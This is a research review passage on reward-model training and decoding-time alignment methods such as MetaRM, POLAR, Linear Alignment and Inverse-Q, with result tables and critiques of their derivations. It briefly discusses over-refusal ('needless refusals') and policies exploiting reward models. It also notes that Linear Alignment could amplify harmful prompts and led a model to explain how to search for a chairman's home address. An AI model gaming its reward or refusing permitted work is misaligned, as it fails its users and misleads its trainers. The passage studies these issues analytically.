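The sum covers every pair of answers, and k is the number of answers. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Shift the reward model's parameters temporarily in the direction that increases J.
2. With the shifted parameters, compute the ordinary loss on a batch of the old labeled pairs.
3. Apply the gradient of that loss to the original parameters.

Dou and colleagues argue that this gives more weight to the old pairs that also help separate the new answers. Their derivation is approximate because it treats as constant a term that depends on the model's parameters. J also increases whenever scores move apart, even if the worse answer gets the higher score, so a correct ranking depends on the old pairs alone.

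After each round of PPO, the method adapts the reward model to the new policy and starts another round. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which human raters preferred the resulting 7B model's answer, followed by the percentage in which they preferred the SFT model's. The rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
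| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69–19 |

The answers improved for three rounds in dialogue and four in summarization, then got slightly worse. Each comparison used 100 prompts, so a four-point drop could easily be chance, but the decline appeared in all three tasks and in GPT-4's judgments too.

Human raters also preferred MetaRM's answers to those of ordinary PPO, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness and 67% to 5% on helpfulness, and to those of DPO by 53% to 33% on harmlessness. These comparisons favor MetaRM because they use its best round, picked from the same evaluation. The main results also do not include several rounds of PPO with an unchanged reward model, so some of the gain may come from extra training. Part II and the preprint *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) report the same round-by-round results, so neither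 independently confirms the other.

MetaRM's accuracy on held-out preference pairs was about the same as an ordinary reward model's. As in Part I, accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict how useful a reward model would be for PPO.

Later methods collect new data as the policy changes. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) trains a small additional model to estimate the gap between the old preference data and the current policy, and uses that model to coordinate the sampling of new answers with training.

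### Group invariant learning

Members of the same group also tried changing how the policy learns from the reward. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed that reinforcement learning tends to collect easy rewards and neglect harder examples. This problem resembles the shortcuts in Gao's earlier work on dataset bias. Gao is not an author of this paper, but 11 of its 12 authors also worked on Part I.

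A classifier attached to the critic splits the policy's answers into two groups, which don't have to be defined in advance, and learns to make the difference between their average returns as large as possible. The policy learns to maximize its overall return minus a penalty for that difference. Training alternates between the two, so the grouping adjusts to differences in the current policy's performance.

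The method also multiplies the KL penalty by the probability that an answer belongs to the better-performing group. Easy examples, where the policy might exploit the reward model, get a strong penalty, and hard ones get a weaker penalty that gives the policy more room to explore.

Human raters preferred the method to PPO with a fixed KL penalty by 39% to 26% on harmful prompts and 29% to 11% on helpfulness. Its advantage over DPO on harmful prompts was only 31% to 27%. Without the group objective, GPT-4 judged it almost equal to PPO on harmful prompts, so the adaptive penalty alone contributed little there.

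Zhu et al. also optimize for the worst case in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2025). They focus on the regions of the data most relevant to human preferences, which limits the influence of hard but irrelevant examples.

### Scoring answers against a reference

In 2025 Gao was fourth of ten authors on *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, which covers the types of reward model, their uses and their open problems. That July, Gao was eleventh of 22 authors on *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which changes what a reward model learns. Dou, Liu and colleagues point out that a standard for good answers often has an opposite that reverses the ranking, so a reward model trained on one standard may be of little use for another. Their method, POLAR, first teaches the reward model to recognize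 whether two answers came from the same language model, a skill that doesn't depend on any standard.

The training data come from a large and varied collection of language models. For a prompt p, one model writes answers A₁ and A₂ and another writes B. The loss is

−log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but the score now measures how well an answer matches a reference, A₁. No person has to label anything, so the method can generate as much data as it needs.

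In a second stage, people rank three answers to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During PPO, the reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a reference answer written by a person or a strong language model.

The argument for the method comes from the KL-penalized objective. If π* is the best policy under a reward r, then

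r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_init(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π_init is the starting policy. A reward therefore amounts to a description of how the ideal policy differs from the starting one. That makes it reasonable to train a reward model on differences between policies, but it does not show that resembling a good model's answer makes an answer good. Two models can write equally good answers in different styles. The human rankings have to teach the reward model which differences matter.

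On a test of predicting human preferences, the 7B POLAR model was right 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. POLAR had the top-ranked answer as a reference. To make the comparison fairer, Dou and colleagues tested the earlier models both with and without that answer in the prompt and used the better result.

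They then ran PPO on four language models. The table shows average scores on 20 benchmarks. WorldPM, with 72B parameters, is the largest of the earlier reward models they tested.

| Policy | Before PPO | With WorldPM 72B | With POLAR 1.8B | With POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
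| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

POLAR's access to reference answers explains only part of its gain. On InternLM3, supervised fine-tuning on the same references left the average at 56.4. With a conventional 7B reward model trained on the same human rankings, the average reached 59.7. Giving the reward model references raised the average to 60.8, and adding the new pre-training raised it to 63.2, so the pre-training contributed more than the references at this size.

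The reward models without this pre-training predicted preferences almost as well, and fell behind only when used for PPO. The 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR were also about equal at predicting preferences, but Llama scored 3.6 points higher with the 7B version.

Larger models should continue to help, though slowly. Across five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, validation loss was proportional to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters. At that rate, a model ten times larger has about 9% lower loss.

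POLAR needs far fewer human rankings than a conventional reward model needs comparisons, so there are fewer labels to get wrong. But every training prompt needs a reference answer, and any bias in those answers directly biases the reward. For open-ended questions, whoever writes or selects the answers decides which preferences the policy learns.

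## Linear Alignment: steering a model's output without training

PPO, DPO and the reward models behind them all work by changing a model's parameters. In *Linear Alignment*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach is indirect. People see only a model's answers, so the real goal of RLHF is to control them, and it may be possible to calculate an aligned model's output without training one. Their method places a principle prompt, a short text stating the preference the answer should follow, before the conversation and amplifies its effect on every token. Gao and Qiming Ge of Fudan University are equal first authors of the paper, which appeared at ICML 2024.

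In the paper's illustration, a user asks about famous mathematicians, and the principle prompt identifies the user as a child. The ordinary model lists Euclid and Archimedes in textbook style, but with Linear Alignment it calls Euclid a "math detective".

### One token at a time

The method produces each token in five steps:

1. Run the model on the conversation twice, with and without the principle prompt.
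2. Subtract the unprompted logits from the prompted ones.
3. Divide this difference by its length, so that its length becomes one.
4. Multiply the result by a chosen step size and add it to the unprompted logits.
5. Sample a token, add it to the answer and repeat.

Gao and colleagues call the comparison self-contrastive decoding, because it contrasts the model with itself.

In an invented example with a three-token vocabulary, the unprompted logits are (2, 1, 0), which give the second token a probability of 24.5%. The prompted logits are (1.8, 1.4, 0), which raise it to 36.5%, still behind the first token. The difference is (−0.2, 0.4, 0), and dividing it by its length of 0.447 gives (−0.447, 0.894, 0). A step of 1.5 in this direction from the unprompted logits gives about (1.33, 2.34, 0), which raises the second token's probability to about 68.5% and puts it ahead of the first.

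Because of the division, the method moves the logits equally far at every token, even where the prompt has little effect, so it can amplify noise. Suppose the prompt had changed the logits only a tenth as much, to (1.98, 1.04, 0). The prompt alone would raise the second token's probability from 24.5% to just 25.6%, but the method would still raise it to 68.5%.

The division also makes the result change when the same constant is added to every prompted logit, even though this leaves their probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to all three, for example, changes the difference, and the second token ends up at 33.8% instead of 68.5%. Converting the logits to log-probabilities before subtracting would avoid this.

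It is also unclear how the published algorithm fits the experiments, where a step of about 3 worked best. If a change of length 3 is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each logit moves by only 0.017, which barely affects the output. Either the prompt's effect was concentrated on a few tokens, or the experiments did not normalize the difference exactly as the published algorithm does.

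### The derivation

Let μ₀ be the unprompted logits, μ the new ones, and Q(μ) the expected future reward. Gao and colleagues first replace Q with a straight-line approximation:

Q(μ) ≈ Q(μ₀) + g · (μ − μ₀),

where g is the gradient of Q at μ₀. A straight line has no maximum, so the problem needs a limit on how far μ can move. They assign each possible μ a probability density that falls with its distance from μ₀, and require the negative logarithm of that density to be at most δ. For ordinary distance (p = 2 in the paper's notation), this means

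φ‖μ − μ₀‖² + log Z ≤ δ,

where φ controls how quickly the density falls and Z normalizes it. The distance can therefore be at most √((δ − log Z)/φ). The best use of that distance is to move straight along g, so the solution is

μ* = μ₀ + √((δ − log Z)/φ) · g/‖g‖.

The paper gives the step size as √(φ/(δ − log Z)), which is the reciprocal of the correct distance given in its appendix. If φ is 1 and δ − log Z is 4, the correct step is 2 and the printed one is 0.5. The printed formula would also shorten the step as the limit loosened. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because Gao and colleagues tuned the step by hand.

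This solution is exact only for a simplified problem in which Q is linear and the method optimizes one token at a time, whereas RLHF optimizes whole answers. The linear approximation is also most reliable for small steps, but the method's usefulness depends on taking larger ones.

Without a reward model to supply g, Gao and colleagues use the difference between the prompted and unprompted outputs. They define the direction as the output under the chosen preference minus the average output under all preferences, and assume that the unprompted output is that average. This assumption is doubtful for a chat model, which has usually learned one default style. The averaging also applies to probabilities, while the algorithm subtracts logits. For example, if a token in a two-token vocabulary has a probability of 99% under one preference and 50% under another, equally likely one, averaging the probabilities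 gives 74.5%, but averaging the logits gives about 91%.

The derivation also does not show that people prefer answers that follow the prompt more strongly, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Tests against trained models

Gao and colleagues tested the method on two 7B models, Vicuna and Mistral, with prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset. In their principle prompt, they asked the model to avoid factual errors, decline dangerous requests with an explanation, stay on topic and add useful background. They compared the results with PPO and DPO, both trained on comparisons from the same dataset, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

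The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred Linear Alignment, called a tie, or preferred the other method, in percent.

| Compared with | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 41 / 40 / 19 | 33 / 47 / 20 |
| DPO | 39 / 39 / 22 | 38 / 45 / 17 |
| PPO | 36 / 38 / 26 | 27 / 48 / 25 |
| Best of 16 | 34 / 35 / 31 | 32 / 41 / 27 |
| Best of 50 | 38 / 24 / 38 | 28 / 48 / 24 |

Human evaluators gave broadly similar verdicts, preferring Linear Alignment to Vicuna's SFT model by 43% to 20%. The improvement over SFT looks real, but the small leads mean little. The paper gives three different win rates for the same comparison with Mistral's SFT model (33%, 35% and 37%), so the 27–25 result against PPO is effectively a draw.

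The trained baselines were also at a disadvantage because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the SFT models already gave better answers than those in the open preference data. This probably hurt DPO more than PPO, since DPO learns directly from the dataset's answers, while PPO learns from answers the policy generates. The results show that Linear Alignment can compete with PPO and DPO trained on old data, but not that it can replace RLHF that uses good data.

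A user could also write the principle into the prompt, which takes almost no effort. The next table compares this with Linear Alignment, showing each method's wins, ties and losses against the SFT model.

| Model | Linear Alignment | Principle prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 47 / 32 / 21 | 41 / 37 / 22 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41 / 40 / 19 | 31 / 53 / 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 / 45 / 18 | 28 / 55 / 17 |
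| Qwen1.5-7B | 34 / 46 / 20 | 26 / 53 / 21 |
| Qwen-14B | 41 / 49 / 10 | 20 / 64 / 16 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30 / 58 / 12 | 22 / 63 / 15 |
| Qwen-72B | 32 / 54 / 14 | 16 / 69 / 15 |

The prompt alone achieved most of the improvement on three of the four smaller models, the exception being Qwen1.5-7B. Linear Alignment raised wins minus losses by only 7 to 9 points over the prompt alone on all four, compared with 11 to 27 points on the three larger models. The prompt alone made almost no overall difference to Qwen-72B, perhaps because its ordinary answers already followed these general principles, but amplifying the prompt's effect still helped.

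### Personal preferences

Gao and colleagues also built a test of personal preferences, with 536 multiple-choice items on technology, daily life, careers, health and diet. Each item describes a user, asks a question and offers four answers, each written for a different user. In one item, a busy professional who wants high-intensity training asks for a quick morning workout. The options are a circuit of burpees and squat jumps, a yoga sequence, some gentle exercises, and strength training for runners.

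| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With Linear Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53.8 | 57.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.1 | 67.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| ChatGPT | 76.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | – |

The test picks the target user at random, so a model without the description would score about 25% by guessing. The ordinary scores must therefore come from models that had the description in their prompts, which makes this a direct comparison with prompting. It also suggests that the method started from the prompted logits here, contrary to the published algorithm.

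Mistral leads ChatGPT by about three questions. GPT-4 generated most of the questions from 60 real queries, which may have raised its score. Choosing an answer that suits a user is also easier than writing one, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

The two Llama models, which had already gone through RLHF, improved less than the other two. Gao and colleagues suspect that training too heavily for general helpfulness and harmlessness makes a model less responsive to individual preferences, but they did not test this.

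### Costs and side effects

Linear Alignment needs about twice the computation of ordinary generation, because it runs the model twice for each token. The two runs can go in parallel, so Vicuna slowed only from 46 to 42.4 tokens a second. Memory use rose by about 9%. But these figures are for one request at a time, when a GPU has spare capacity. On a busy server, the extra runs would compete with other users' requests.

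The method can also damage other abilities. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, Mistral's score on SQuAD 2.0, where the model writes short answers about a passage, fell from 51.1 to 41.7. This contradicts their claim that the losses were mainly on tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options, and that tasks where the model writes an answer were unaffected. PPO and DPO also lowered the SQuAD score, to 43.7 and 36.8. Linear Alignment may have lowered it because the principle prompt asks for extra background, which a short-answer test penalizes. Some scores improved. On HumanEval, a programming test, Vicuna's doubled from 7.3 to 14.6.

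Linear Alignment amplifies everything in the prompt, including both the principle that the model should refuse risky requests and the principle that it should offer guidance. When a user asked for a company chairman's home address, the SFT model declined to give it. With Linear Alignment, the model also declined, but then explained how to search for the address in public records.

Linear Alignment's algorithm does not distinguish good principles from harmful ones, so anyone who can read and change a model's logits could use it to amplify a prompt that asks for harmful answers. Gao and colleagues tested only benign principles, but they say in their impact statement that their techniques improve security and minimize the risk of malicious behavior.

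### Contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance

Subtracting one output from another was already an established technique. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) uses two models, a strong "expert" and a weak "amateur", and scores each token by

log p_expert − log p_amateur.

This favors tokens that are much more probable under the expert than under the amateur. A rare token can score well if its probability under the amateur is almost zero, so the method first removes any token that is implausible under the expert, a filter that Linear Alignment lacks.

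Gao and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply contrastive decoding to changes in a single model's output in order to align it with preferences. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, had done something very similar seven months earlier. They borrowed classifier-free guidance from image generation, where it makes a picture follow its description more closely. For text, the rule is

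log p_new = log p(without prompt) + γ · [log p(with prompt) − log p(without prompt)],

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A γ of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives ordinary prompting, and anything higher exaggerates the prompt's effect. In the three-token example, Linear Alignment's step of 1.5 is the same as a γ of 3.35.

Sanchez and colleagues also tested the rule on system prompts, which set a chatbot's general behavior. They combined 25 system prompts, such as a request for sad answers, with 46 user questions, and subtracted the output under the default system prompt. At a γ of 3, people judged the guided answer more faithful to the system prompt 75% of the time. The guided answers were just as relevant to the user's question, but they became less relevant at a γ of 4 or higher.

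*Linear Alignment* does not cite this work. Its new contributions are the normalization, the argument from constrained optimization, the comparison with PPO and DPO, and the personal-preference test. The normalization makes the biggest practical difference. When the prompt raises a token's probability only from 24.5% to 25.6%, guidance with a γ of 3.35 raises it to 28.2%, while Linear Alignment raises it to 68.5%.

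Guidance also fits more naturally with the KL penalty. Under this penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward. If r is the logarithm of the ratio of the prompted probability to the unprompted one, the result is exactly classifier-free guidance with γ = 1/β.

The contrast also works in reverse. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues, including Gao as fourth author, subtract the effect of a prompt that stresses safety. This cut needless refusals by 20% on average with little effect on safety. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) objects that always adding or always subtracting the refusal signal cannot reduce needless refusals while keeping a model safe.

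### Training the contrast into the model

Later in 2024 Gao returned to changing parameters. *Inverse-Q* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to reproduce the contrast so that it needs only one run per token afterward. Gao is second author and contributed equally with Han Xia, and the paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2024. This time Gao and Xia cite Sanchez and colleagues, whose rule they use without normalization, with a strength of 1.2 to 1.5.

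The model writes answers to prompts from HH-RLHF. For each token, the loss is the squared difference between the logarithm of its current probability and the logarithm of its target probability under the contrast. At a strength of 1.4, the second token in the earlier example has a target of 42%. Training needs no preference labels, reward model or critic, and took about two hours on eight GPUs. The drawback is that a new preference requires new training.

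GPT-4 preferred the resulting Vicuna-7B to its SFT model by 62% to 29%, to the prompted model by 53% to 41%, and to PPO by 50% to 43%. Much of the gain came from the prompt. At a strength of 1, the method only makes the model behave as if it had the prompt, and it already led SFT by 25 points, compared with 32 at the best strength. For Vicuna-13B, the corresponding leads were 18 and 29 points.

The theory has a mistake in a central formula. Xia and colleagues want to show that moving a policy b toward a better policy a always improves b. They define the new policy as (1 − δ)b + δ(b − a), which simplifies to b − δa. This policy moves away from a, and its probabilities add up to 1 − δ instead of 1. They presumably meant (1 − δ)b + δa. Even with that correction, the argument assumes that the contrast gives a better policy.

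### Other methods that work during generation

A related method appeared within weeks of Linear Alignment, in the preprint *ICDPO* (2024). In the conference version, Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, put a few good example answers in the prompt instead of a written principle. The model writes several complete answers, and the method keeps the one with the highest score:

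log p(answer | examples and question) − log p(answer | question).

Unlike Linear Alignment, this method only chooses among answers the prompted model has already written. On Mistral, the average score from a separate reward model was −11.8 without examples, 63.7 with them, and 68.8 when the contrast was also used to pick the answer. Improved scoring and a search for relevant examples raised the score to 73.6, compared with 69.3 for DPO. Here too, most of the gain came from the prompt. Song and colleagues did not compare their method with Linear Alignment.

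*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) divides methods that steer a model's output without training into prompting, reward-guided decoding, and output correction. *T-POP* (2025) places Linear Alignment among the lightweight methods that adapt a fixed model to one user.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct later test in *Amulet*, with Linear Alignment as their strongest baseline. Their method starts from the prompted output and makes dozens of small updates for each token. Each update moves further from the unprompted output, while KL terms limit the change. They tested four models on four datasets with four preferences: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting. Amulet had the highest reward-model score in 75% of the 64 combinations, and Linear Alignment in 20%. For creative answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the average score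 was 0.34 with the prompt alone, 0.43 with Linear Alignment and 0.56 with Amulet. The corresponding scores for Qwen2-7B were much closer, at 0.34, 0.35 and 0.37.

These results are also independent evidence that Linear Alignment improves on prompting. Its average score across the datasets was higher than that of the prompt alone in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and preference, and tied in the other.

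But the model must already understand the prompt. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) says its own, similar method requires a model that has the necessary knowledge but follows the principle only partly, and that other models need training. Zhang and colleagues' results on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, support this, since Linear Alignment scored lower than the prompt alone for three of the four preferences.

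Amulet usually worked best with 40 to 80 updates per token, and its scores fell with too many, even on capable models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the method then overfits the contrast, which only approximates what the user wants. PPO can overfit a reward model in much the same way.
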